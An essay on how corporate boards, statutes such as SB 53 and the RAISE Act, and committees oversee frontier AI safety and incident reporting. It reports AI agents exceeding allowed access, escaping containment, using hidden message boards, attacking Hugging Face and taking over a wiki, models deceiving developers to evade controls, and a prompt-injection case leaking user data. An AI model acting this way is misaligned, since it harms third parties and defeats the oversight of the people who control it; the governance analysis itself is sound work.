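SB 53 lets developers decide most of the board's role, but it requires that reports from an internal channel for staff concerns reach directors. It also requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, which makes the promises in them legally binding. If a developer promises in its framework that a person will approve every release of a dangerous model, skipping the approval breaks the law. This gives developers' lawyers a reason to draft vaguely, because a developer that promises less has fewer ways to break the law.

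The statute also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This gives shareholders of an AI developer a specific law to cite if they use Arlen's argument. Her argument applies only to mission-critical risks, though, and one minor misstatement would rarely drive customers away.

The incident-reporting duty is narrower. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human supervision, or a model that escapes control. A company must report harm from such a risk. It must also report when a model deceives its developer to get around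 controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. Such deception may not hurt anyone, so the law covers at least one kind of near miss.

New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same definitions. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while SB 53 requires a description of how the company "approaches" it. New York also gives companies much less time to report incidents. The 72-hour limit starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot gain time by delaying its own conclusion.

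Both states leave enforcement of penalties to their attorneys general. New York's amendment cut its maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. IRMI explains that the penalties apply to failing to report an incident, missing documents and false statements. Members of the public cannot sue under the RAISE Act.

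The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. These developers must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and document and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties and sets deadlines. It also asks companies to make specific people or bodies responsible for overseeing the risks, and suggests a board committee. Companies that ignore the code are still legally required to meet the Act's duties.

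| Rules | Status in October 2026 | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
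| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | In force since August 2025; the Commission has had power to fine since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Open to companies that choose to sign | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for serious security breaches, including theft of weights; 10 for deaths; 15 for other serious harm | None of its own |

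The AI Act also has rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed these rules to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others.

A company may break a reporting rule without suffering much harm as a result. If an AI agent damages a customer's systems and the company reports it two weeks late, the delay did not cause the damage. Shareholders suing over the lost business would need to identify a safety rule the company broke, such as a promise in its framework to keep agents confined.

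### Computer intrusion and defective products

The AI statutes would not cover most attacks by AI agents, because few would kill anyone or cause $1 billion in damage. Older computer crime laws may apply instead. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids people from intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Courts have not settled whose intention counts when an agent breaks into a computer that nobody told it to enter. A developer could argue that no employee intended the access. That argument would be weaker if directors knew that the agents tended to break into computers and approved another run without better containment.

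Product liability lets an injured person recover damages for a defective product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed such claims to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. A revised EU directive treats software as a product and will apply to products sold from December 9, 2026.

The duty of oversight covers safety statutes more clearly than it covers product liability. A company can owe damages for a defect without breaking any regulation, and Delaware judges have mostly discussed regulations and criminal law. Blue Bell and Boeing faced both binding safety rules and the risk of injury claims. A court would probably have little sympathy for a board that knowingly left a dangerous product on sale, even if the victims' claims rested on case law rather than a statute, but no Delaware court has ruled on this question for AI.

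### Three invented companies

Suppose a Delaware company earns $20 billion a year from a single family of frontier models. AI safety is almost certainly mission-critical for this company, because one serious accident could drive away customers throughout the business. The company also has statutory safety duties, and a European fine could reach $600 million. If managers told the board that they had switched off monitoring the company promised in its California framework, and the directors let this continue, shareholders would have a strong red-flag claim.

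One of the same company's agents might escape a test environment and hurt nobody, but frighten customers into cancelling contracts. If the company had not promised to contain its agents and had broken no other law, shareholders would face the same obstacle as in the SolarWinds case. The directors should still want to hear about the escape, but a court might regard it as a business risk.

A for-profit hospital group might use AI to look for tumours in scans. Patient safety is central to a hospital whatever technology it uses. If the software reads every scan, a rise in missed tumours belongs in the board's regular safety reports, but a trial on one ward may not. Federal rules give hospitals ten working days to report a death that a medical device may have caused, and Medicare rules make the governing body responsible for a quality programme. It is uncertain whether the duty covers a gradual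 decline in accuracy that leads to malpractice suits but breaches no regulation.

A clothing retailer's chatbot that answers questions about delivery and returns is unlikely to be mission-critical, and its mistakes tend to cost little. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about a fare. The retailer's board can normally leave such errors to managers.

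The retailer's answer could change if it started selling medicines and the chatbot recommended doses, or if managers told the board that the chatbot regularly denied customers refunds the company owed them. Directors who knowingly let the denials continue could face a claim like the one over overdraft fees at Regions, even though the chatbot is a small part of the business.

### Whether AI changes the standard

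Matera argues that AI changes the evidence in an oversight case but not the legal standard. Directors do not have to understand how a model works, and they have not consciously ignored a warning if an automated monitor never produced it. But signs that the monitor itself is failing may count as warnings. His examples are falling accuracy, an unexplained change in the number of alerts, and whistleblower complaints about problems the software missed.

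*Algorithmic Oversight*, by Matera, recommends that boards make a manager responsible for each important monitoring system, review each system's performance and limits, and arrange for someone to report anomalies upward. He adds that directors should periodically check whether their reliance on experts is still reasonable. AI systems generate detailed records, which could help either side in court.

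He is right about the standard. The judge in the Marriott case said that growing cyber threats did not make an oversight claim easier to plead. But he may overstate how much checking courts require. SolarWinds's directors won even though they had received no committee report on cybersecurity in 26 months and had not asked for one. His warning signs will also reach directors only if someone measures the monitor's errors and reports them to the board.

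Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* makes the bolder argument that bad faith is easier to show when a company deliberately adopts a design that lets self-modifying AI erase the records managers need to explain its behaviour. Such AI can make lasting changes to its own code or training with little human approval, and it becomes better at changing itself with each round. If it erases those records, managers may have nothing to report to the board. The post treats this as a design choice because a company can save money and time by dropping permanent logs or human approval.

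A deliberate decision to spend less on monitoring is not enough to show bad faith, because directors make deliberate decisions about costs all the time and Delaware courts normally protect those decisions. The post itself notes elsewhere that bad faith requires more. It describes the strongest case as one in which advisers told directors that a design would make the system impossible to monitor, and the directors went ahead without adequate controls.

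The post also recommends that the general counsel present the safety of self-modifying systems to the board as a legal and safety obligation, because shareholders lost SolarWinds partly because the case concerned business risk. This is sensible where a statute applies, and it may make directors take the subject more seriously, but calling a risk legal in the board papers does not create a law for the company to break. The post suggests that a mid-sized logistics company whose routing software rewrites its own code could be a cleaner test case than a research lab. But the logistics company's shareholders would probably have a harder case to make, because SB 53 would not cover the company and they would need to find another law.

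### Other company forms and jurisdictions

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation owe the same duty of oversight as other Delaware directors. If the charter names safe AI as a public benefit, they will find it hard to argue that AI safety is peripheral. However, failing to balance that benefit against profit is not by itself bad faith unless the charter says so.

A nonprofit parent has no shareholders, and the state attorney general normally enforces its directors' duties. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation controls its for-profit company. When Delaware's attorney general accepted that structure in October 2025, one condition was that the for-profit's directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security matters. The foundation can also replace those directors, which is a quicker remedy than a lawsuit.

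Nevada protects directors more than Delaware does. Its statute makes them personally liable only for a breach that involves intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law, and this protection applies without a charter clause. Directors who knowingly let managers break SB 53 could still be liable. Shareholders would find it harder to win a claim that directors had merely failed to set up a reporting system.

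Texas passed a similar rule for listed companies in 2025. Texas also lets them set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3 per cent, that a shareholder or group of shareholders must own before bringing a derivative suit. Tesla adopted the full 3 per cent. At a company worth $1 trillion, that is $30 billion of shares, so few investors could sue even over a clear failure.

UK law expects more of directors on paper. Section 174 of the Companies Act 2006 requires reasonable care, skill and diligence. A careless director can therefore be liable without acting in bad faith, and the company cannot excuse her in advance. After a trader's hidden losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, judges held that directors must stay informed about the business and supervise the people they delegate to. These duties cover business risk as well as legal risk, though judges give directors wide discretion over commercial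 decisions.

Shareholders rarely enforce the UK duty in court, because they need a judge's permission to continue a derivative claim. In 2023, the High Court refused permission to ClientEarth, an environmental group that held shares in Shell and wanted to sue Shell's directors over climate risk. The government can also ask a court to ban an unfit director from running companies for up to 15 years, usually after a company has failed.

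## Giving a board committee the power to get information

A board that wants to hear about AI incidents has to make particular directors responsible for the subject and give them the means to get information. Most boards would do this through a committee. The committee's charter, in which the board sets out the committee's tasks and powers, determines whether members can seek information themselves or must wait for managers to bring it.

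### The full board, the audit committee or a new committee

If the full board oversees AI safety itself, every director hears the same reports, but the board must also cover budgets, acquisitions and executive pay in perhaps six meetings a year. A committee of three or four directors can meet at short notice and read longer papers. Delaware law lets a board delegate most of its powers to a committee, even one with a single member. The other directors still owe the duty of oversight, so the committee must report back to them, which SolarWinds's cybersecurity committee failed to do.

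The simplest choice is to add AI safety to the audit committee's work. A company listed on a major US exchange must normally have an audit committee of independent directors, who do not work for the company or have significant ties to it. Federal securities rules let the committee hire its own lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense. New York Stock Exchange rules also require it to discuss how the company manages risk and to meet separately with managers, internal auditors and outside auditors. These are strong powers, but Boeing's audit committee did not cover aircraft safety. Boards pick audit committee members mainly for their knowledge of finance, and the members have accounts to review every quarter.

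A separate safety committee takes more of directors' time. A frontier developer can justify the extra time, because a single accident could damage its whole business. A hospital group that uses AI to read scans would do better to use the committee that already reviews patient safety, which can compare the software's missed tumours with the doctors'. A clothing retailer can have its audit committee oversee its chatbot.

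The committee's members need independence from managers and enough time, and at least one must be able to read a safety test and notice what the testers left out. Few people have the independence, time and expertise, since many of those who understand frontier models best work for the developers, buy from them or own their shares. Some experts may also fear the greater liability that Clovis's expert directors faced. A board could pair one AI researcher with directors from aviation or medicine, who may know little about models but have read accident reports.

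### Four powers to put in the charter

Delaware directors already have a broad legal right to see company records, but a director can ask only for records she knows about. The committee's charter can solve this by giving members direct access to the system where engineers log incidents, so they can check any summary they receive against the entries it is based on.

Members also need to question staff without managers in the room. A director who spoke only to the two Cruise executives who kept the fleet running might never have learned that their engineers had asked about grounding it. If the charter requires a private session with the head of safety at every meeting, holding one won't seem like an accusation. The committee should also have to approve the dismissal of the head of safety, as many audit committees do for the head of internal audit.

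Private sessions also give employees an approved way to raise concerns. Common Dreams, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

A budget for outside advisers matters because directors work part-time and otherwise rely on the judgment of the people they supervise. The committee should be able to choose and pay an adviser without asking the chief executive.

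The power to delay a release also helps the committee get information, because managers who need its approval have a reason to answer its questions quickly. But this power helps little with accidents that happen before anyone proposes a release, such as the attack on Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal testing. A committee that wants to prevent such accidents needs power over training and testing as well, or at least a rule that managers must tell it when a test goes wrong.

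### OpenAI's board in 2023

OpenAI's board had more power in 2023 than most boards do. It governed a nonprofit that controlled the business, so no shareholder could vote the directors out. On November 17, four of the six directors fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications" with the board (quoted in Quartz). They gave the public almost no detail. Most of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days the board agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had fired him lost their seats.

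Helen Toner, one of the three, has since said that Altman misled the board "on multiple occasions" about how the company handled safety, Quartz reported. In a podcast interview in May 2024, she said he had given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not judge how well those processes worked. She also said that he had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that she had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter.

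OpenAI's directors got some of their most damaging information privately. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and one of the four directors who voted to fire Sam Altman, testified in October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman at the independent directors' request. Much of the evidence came from screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak, and he had not checked some of its claims with the people involved. A board with regular private sessions and its own investigator could have tested those claims months earlier.

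Two new OpenAI directors, Bret Taylor, who became the board's chair, and Larry Summers, rejected Toner's account in *The Economist* in May 2024. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months, and that they had found Altman forthcoming. They also cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. The firm concluded that the old board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not over product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had the authority to fire Altman but that his conduct did not require it.

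OpenAI published only a summary of the review. The review's conclusions and Toner's complaint can both be true, because directors may lose trust in a chief executive who gives them poor information even if no product is unsafe. The summary does not establish whether the board received accurate information about safety. Either way, the directors could legally remove the chief executive but could not explain their reasons well enough to make the decision last.

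### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, shortly after it broke up the team that worked on controlling highly capable AI. Altman was one of the first members but left in September, when OpenAI made the committee independent of management under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Quartz reported that the other members were Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman; the retired general Paul Nakasone; and the former Sony executive Nicole Seligman. Managers had to brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and the committee could delay a release until they dealt with its concerns.

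In October 2025, OpenAI committed to two states that the committee would have these powers. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates, made them a condition of accepting the company's new structure. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to serve, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

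The agreement signed by the California Attorney General (2025) sets out the committee's position in some detail:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, and a contract with the for-profit company gives it an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security.
- It can require measures to reduce risk, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
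- Its chair cannot be a director of the for-profit company but may attend all meetings of that company's board and committees.
- The chair receives everything the for-profit board regularly receives, plus anything else that board is given about safety and security.
- The for-profit company must provide staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, including access to research, models and employees. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

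The chair's right to information covers only what managers have already told the for-profit board. If they don't tell that board about an escaped agent, the clause doesn't entitle Kolter to hear about it either. His access to employees and research may be more valuable, because he could use it to find out what managers had left out, but he would have to know there was something to look for. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, also lets the committee demand reports from managers.

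| Power | Audit committee of a company on the New York Stock Exchange | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Get documents | Receives accounts and auditors' reports; members have every director's right to company records | The chair receives what the for-profit board receives; the committee can demand reports from managers |
| Question staff alone | Must meet separately with managers, internal auditors and outside auditors | The nonprofit can ask for access to employees; the California agreement does not mention private meetings |
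| Hire advisers | Yes, at the company's expense | The California agreement does not mention it |
| Stop a release | No special power | Yes |

Kolter described the committee's authority more mildly in an Associated Press interview, which The Independent published as *Who is Zico Kolter?*. He said the committee could "request delays" and that the agreements largely confirmed powers it already had. He would not say whether it had ever stopped a release. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, he testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. His testimony supports the idea that a committee can use control over releases to get answers, but the public does not know which models he meant or what the committee was worried about.

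Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help the committee supervise the business, although it has hired staff to give away money. The campaigners criticize OpenAI and can see only what it publishes, so the committee may have help they don't know about. OpenAI has not released the support agreement, the contract that contains the approval right, or the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. Without those documents, outsiders cannot tell whether "safety and security" covers an internal test or only a release. They also don't know whether anyone told the committee about the containment failures that led up to the Hugging Face attack.

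The two boards have almost the same members. In July 2026, OpenAI appointed two more directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that buys OpenAI's products. Both attorneys general had required OpenAI to have, within a year, at least one nonprofit director besides Kolter who was not on the for-profit board. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website, OpenAI met this condition about six weeks early by appointing Paul Christiano. *OpenAI Report Card* counts two such directors on the 11-member nonprofit board.

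Christiano is an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government. He joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its safety committee on September 9, 2026. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that he is also a non-voting observer on the for-profit board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that no company in the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, and called the figures subjective. He asked the public to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

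His appointment gives the committee a second member who can question engineers on technical points. But Kolter and Christiano, the members with the fewest ties to the business, also have the weakest legal claim to its records. They depend mainly on the agreements and on what they hear as observers, while directors of the for-profit company have a director's ordinary right to its documents.

The agreements also gave California its own source of information. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. The attorney general still sued the nonprofit and the for-profit company in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control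 of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and commissioned an independent one, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has tested the allegations. If the figure is right, committee members should want to know how many of those incidents they had heard about.

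### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic gives outsiders power over who sits on the board. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, and gave it the right to elect a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority. Christiano was one of the first trustees. The directors the trust has chosen include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Anthropic must also tell the trustees before it takes certain major steps. Under the trust's original terms, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

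The trustees do not approve individual models. Under the version of Anthropic's safety policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and an executive called the responsible scaling officer decided whether safeguards were adequate, and the company informed the board and the trust. The officer also had to update the board regularly on serious breaches of the policy, and employees could report the officer's conduct to a director. OpenAI's committee can hold up a single release. Trustees who think managers are hiding something have to work through the directors or replace them, which takes longer, but because they choose most of the board, they can influence everything the company does.

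Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and raised $81 billion, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). The listing brings it under the US rules on audit committees. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing planned for 2027. Listing rules would give an audit committee at either company strong powers over the accounts, but they do not require a safety committee.

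Under Google's policy on dangerous capabilities, one or more councils of managers and staff approve the company's response when a model nears a danger threshold. The board of Google's parent, Alphabet, has long handled most risks through its audit and compliance committee. In 2025 Alphabet agreed to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance to settle a shareholder derivative suit over its antitrust problems. The new committee could also take on AI safety.

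Meta has the clearest example of an information right that managers cannot easily take away, though it concerns privacy. The Federal Trade Commission's 2019 settlement required a privacy committee of independent directors, whom only a supermajority of the board could remove. An outside assessor had to report directly to the committee every quarter. These terms matter at Meta because Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and controls most of the shareholder votes. The settlement did not create a similar committee for AI safety, and Meta's 2025 framework for its most capable models left decisions about them to senior managers.

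SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so SpaceX's directors are now ultimately responsible for its models. They also oversee rockets and satellites, which leaves less time for AI unless they assign it to a committee. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, where shareholders may find it harder to sue directors who fail to do this. xAI's 2025 risk framework proposed making named employees responsible for particular risks, which is useful inside the company but does not give directors any information.

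### What the written frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest comparison of such policies. Researchers at SaferAI, a group that assesses AI companies' risk management, scored twelve developers' published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the people who do that work. For each criterion, the researchers looked for a commitment, quoted the relevant passage, explained the score and suggested an improvement.

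Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18. The gap between common and best practice was widest in governance. A company that copied the strongest governance commitment from each of its rivals would have scored 75 per cent, against a median of 20. Boards could close much of that gap without new research, because banks and airlines made most of the missing commitments long ago.

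Some of the scores cover posts and functions that affect what a committee can learn. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail, and it scored 75 per cent on that point. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, an Emirati company, each scored 25 per cent for mentioning a similar role, and the median was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. A safety committee at one of those seven might have no employee outside the safety team whose job is to check what that team reports.

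The scores record whether companies have made written commitments. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these commitments may not match practice, that the scores do not measure how good the commitments are, and that scoring involved judgment. They took their criteria from the risk framework by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, and Campos and Papadatos also helped write the new study. A low score therefore partly means that a company manages risk differently than SaferAI would.

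A framework can also understate a board's power. OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, so the framework did not mention the committee's power under the state agreements to require safety measures or stop a release. A reader who scored only the framework would have missed OpenAI's most important control over its own releases.

### Boards of ordinary companies

Few companies outside the AI industry have a committee of this kind. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* collects figures from several sources, which measure different things:

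| Who | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune 100 companies (McKinsey) | Boards with any form of AI oversight, such as a committee, a director with AI expertise or an ethics board | 39% |
| S&P 500 companies (report not named) | Companies with at least one director who has AI-related expertise | 13% |
| Directors (McKinsey survey) | Those who say their board has "limited to no knowledge or experience" of AI | 66% |
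| Directors (McKinsey survey) | Those who say AI does not appear on the board's agenda | Nearly one in three |
| National Association of Corporate Directors report | A dedicated committee to oversee AI | 6% |
| National Association of Corporate Directors report | A plan to educate directors about AI | 17% |

The 39 per cent figure is higher than the 6 per cent figure partly because a board needs only one director with a background in AI to count towards it. Most companies can give the subject to an existing committee, so the low number of dedicated committees is not worrying in itself. The boards that never discuss AI are a greater concern, because some of their companies probably use it in work that could injure people or break the law. None of the figures shows whether directors receive incident reports.

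Axios also cites an MIT study that found that companies with AI-literate boards had a return on equity 10.9 percentage points higher than their peers. That is a weak reason to recruit such directors, because successful companies may find it easier to attract them.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company could satisfy its wording by adding a line to the audit committee's charter.

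OpenAI has since given four outside organisations access to its models, source code and monitoring systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says this work supports its commitment under the accord to independent assessments. The assessors can talk to OpenAI's researchers and will publish reports. One assessor, Goodfire, considers those researchers its main audience. OpenAI's safety committee would benefit more if the assessors also reported to it directly, as Meta's privacy assessor did to Meta's committee.

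A signatory can make the promise of a board committee binding by writing it into the safety framework that SB 53 requires.

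## Choosing which incident data directors receive, and when

A safety committee with the right to see every record still has to decide which incidents managers must bring to it unprompted, and how quickly. It can set this out as a reporting line with six steps:

1. A monitor or a person detects a possible incident.
2. Staff confirm it and rate its severity.
3. They notify one accountable officer.
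4. The officer immediately tells directors about any incident above an agreed threshold.
5. Managers cover the remaining incidents in a periodic report.
6. Someone tracks each repair until a test shows that it works.

The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, describes most of these steps. OpenAI may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff use a separate response plan to rate it and determine which "appropriate internal teams" to notify. Response teams then contain the incident and look for its root cause. Managers must present material changes to the framework to OpenAI's safety committee and the board of its Irish subsidiary. The framework has no step for telling directors about an incident, though the response plan may have one.

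### Choices along the reporting line

Automated monitors can read far more agent runs (single attempts at a task) than people can, but they make mistakes. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers, explains that a flag from the company's monitoring tool means only that the agent's actions need review. The tool can miss problems or flag legitimate activity. Board reports should therefore count confirmed incidents and unreviewed flags separately. If reviewers fall behind, the number of confirmed incidents will drop even if the agents are no safer. People also notice problems that nobody designed a monitor to catch, so staff and users need a simple way to report them.

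Staff can rate an incident by the harm it caused or by the harm it could have caused. Actual harm is easier to agree on and triggers fewer alerts, but ignoring potential harm will hide near misses. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) include events that could have caused harm. First ratings are also unreliable, as Cruise's was. The people who built a system know most about it, but they have the most reason to call its failures minor. A company could let any employee raise a rating but let only the head of safety lower one, with a written reason.

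The accountable officer should be one named person with a deputy, because members of a group may each assume that someone else will act. A head of safety will probably understand the incident best. A chief executive can shut a system down fastest but has a stronger interest in keeping it running. If the head of safety must tell the chief executive and the committee chair at the same time, she does not need the chief executive's permission to inform the board.

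Warning signs can take weeks to reach anyone with authority. According to OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that there had been forbidden internet access. The company did not open a security incident until July 5, after the agents' activity had caused an outage in Artifactory, its internal store of software packages. The security team blocked a known route to extra permissions, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the store, which also erased the message board. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity tests before it understood what the message board and the internet access meant for containment. Its agents attacked Hugging Face later that month.

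A repair list could have accurately marked the outage as fixed without mentioning the internet access. Directors should see whether staff have contained the incident, repaired its cause, and had someone other than the repairer test the result. They also need the original due date, because managers who reset the date after every delay never appear late.

Quarterly is a natural choice for the periodic report because it fits most boards' calendars, but a developer can replace its agents within a quarter. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest that developers report test scores for internally used models after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Incident reports could follow the same timetable, so that directors learn early if a new model behaves worse than the old one.

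### When directors should hear immediately

American aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, immediately after an accident or any of several listed events, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls. The duty applies even if everyone lands safely. A board could give its AI managers a similar list:

- a death or serious injury
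- theft of a model's weights
- an agent that gets into a system outside its permitted environment
- a model that evades or disables the controls on it
- a decision to keep a system running despite a serious fault that nobody has repaired
- the return of a problem that managers had reported as fixed

Cruise's directors would have heard under the fifth item that executives had decided not to ground the fleet. An engineer on night duty can check such a list in a few minutes without estimating how much harm an incident might have done.

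A list can miss new kinds of incident. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in spring 2026. OpenAI officials knew about the takeover and chose not to tell the public. The company later said that it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the takeover did not clearly fall under the EU code of practice either, because the code's deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm.

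Neither of OpenAI's reasons would justify not telling directors about the takeover. If agents repeat a known kind of misbehaviour, an earlier fix may have failed, or nobody may have tried to fix it. The list should therefore end with a general duty to report anything else that could change a director's view on whether to keep a system running.

Directors need to hear about an incident while they can still affect the outcome. At Cruise, that meant within hours. The officer can phone the committee chair, follow up with a short note that separates facts from guesses, and send a fuller account a day or two later. Directors should hear no later than regulators do, which in the most serious cases means within 24 hours.

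New York's cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers come close to requiring this kind of notice. The chief information security officer must report to the board in writing at least once a year, and must report significant incidents in good time to the board or a senior officer. Management can therefore receive an incident report without the board seeing it. A board that adapts the rule for AI should require notice to a director.

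Directors would also stop treating urgent calls as urgent if they received too many. Before adopting a list, the committee can ask managers to apply it to the past year's incidents. The list is probably too broad if it would have produced 50 calls, and it is too narrow if it would have missed an incident that directors wish they had known about.

### What each report should contain

An immediate notice will have gaps, but managers can use the same fields from that notice to the final report. Directors can then see which answers have changed.

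| Field | What managers should report | How directors can use it |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Events in order, with the model version and the tools it used | Ask whether other products use the same model or tools |
| Authorised limits crossed | The instruction, permission or published promise that the system broke | See whether the company may have broken the law, and whether a technical barrier failed or there was none |
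| People and systems affected | Customers, staff and outsiders, with a range if the number is uncertain | Decide whom to warn |
| Means of discovery | A monitor, an employee, a user, an outsider or chance | Judge whether the monitors work |
| Timing | When the incident began, when someone detected it, and when the officer and directors heard | Find where the news stalled |
| Cause | Confirmed and suspected causes, with the evidence for each | Check that the repair matches the cause |
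| Repair status | Contained, repaired or tested; the person responsible; the original due date | Follow up at the next meeting |
| What is unknown | Open questions, missing logs and the date of the next update | Avoid treating an early account as final |

Managers should keep these facts apart from any legal advice about them.

Cause is often the hardest field to complete. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into three kinds. System factors come from how a developer trained or built the agent. Contextual factors come from its task, its tools and the information it encounters while working. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, though the researchers do not assume agents think like people.

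Suppose an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The developer failed to filter what the agent read, which is a system factor. The malicious page is a contextual factor, and the agent's failure to tell the page's instructions from the user's is a cognitive error. The company could improve the filter, block untrusted sites or retrain the model. A report that gives the cause as "model error" would point directors only towards retraining.

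Managers may not know what caused a problem even after it is fixed. When Microsoft fixed the flaw in Copilot, outsiders could not tell from public information whether the assistant had failed to recognise the hidden commands or had recognised them and obeyed anyway. Ezell and colleagues concluded that investigators would need the assistant's logs and written reasoning to find out. However, written reasoning does not always match how the model reached its answer. After an April 2025 update made one of OpenAI's models excessively flattering, the company suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to cause the problem.

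Aviation investigators also look for causes in the organisation, using the four-level Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which covers unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, unsafe supervision, and the influence of the organisation. The classification by Ezell and colleagues has no separate category for the last two. A board should add one, because directors can change a release date or a safety budget much more easily than an agent's code. If engineers skipped a containment test to meet a launch date, directors need to read about the launch date as well as the skipped test.

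### How a falling incident rate can mislead

Suppose a company's agents complete 1 million runs in one quarter and 2 million in the next, while monitoring coverage falls from 80 per cent of runs to 40 per cent. Staff confirm 9 incidents in the first quarter and 12 in the second. The raw rate falls from 9 to 6 per million runs, and managers tell the board that incidents have become a third less common, without accounting for the drop in coverage.

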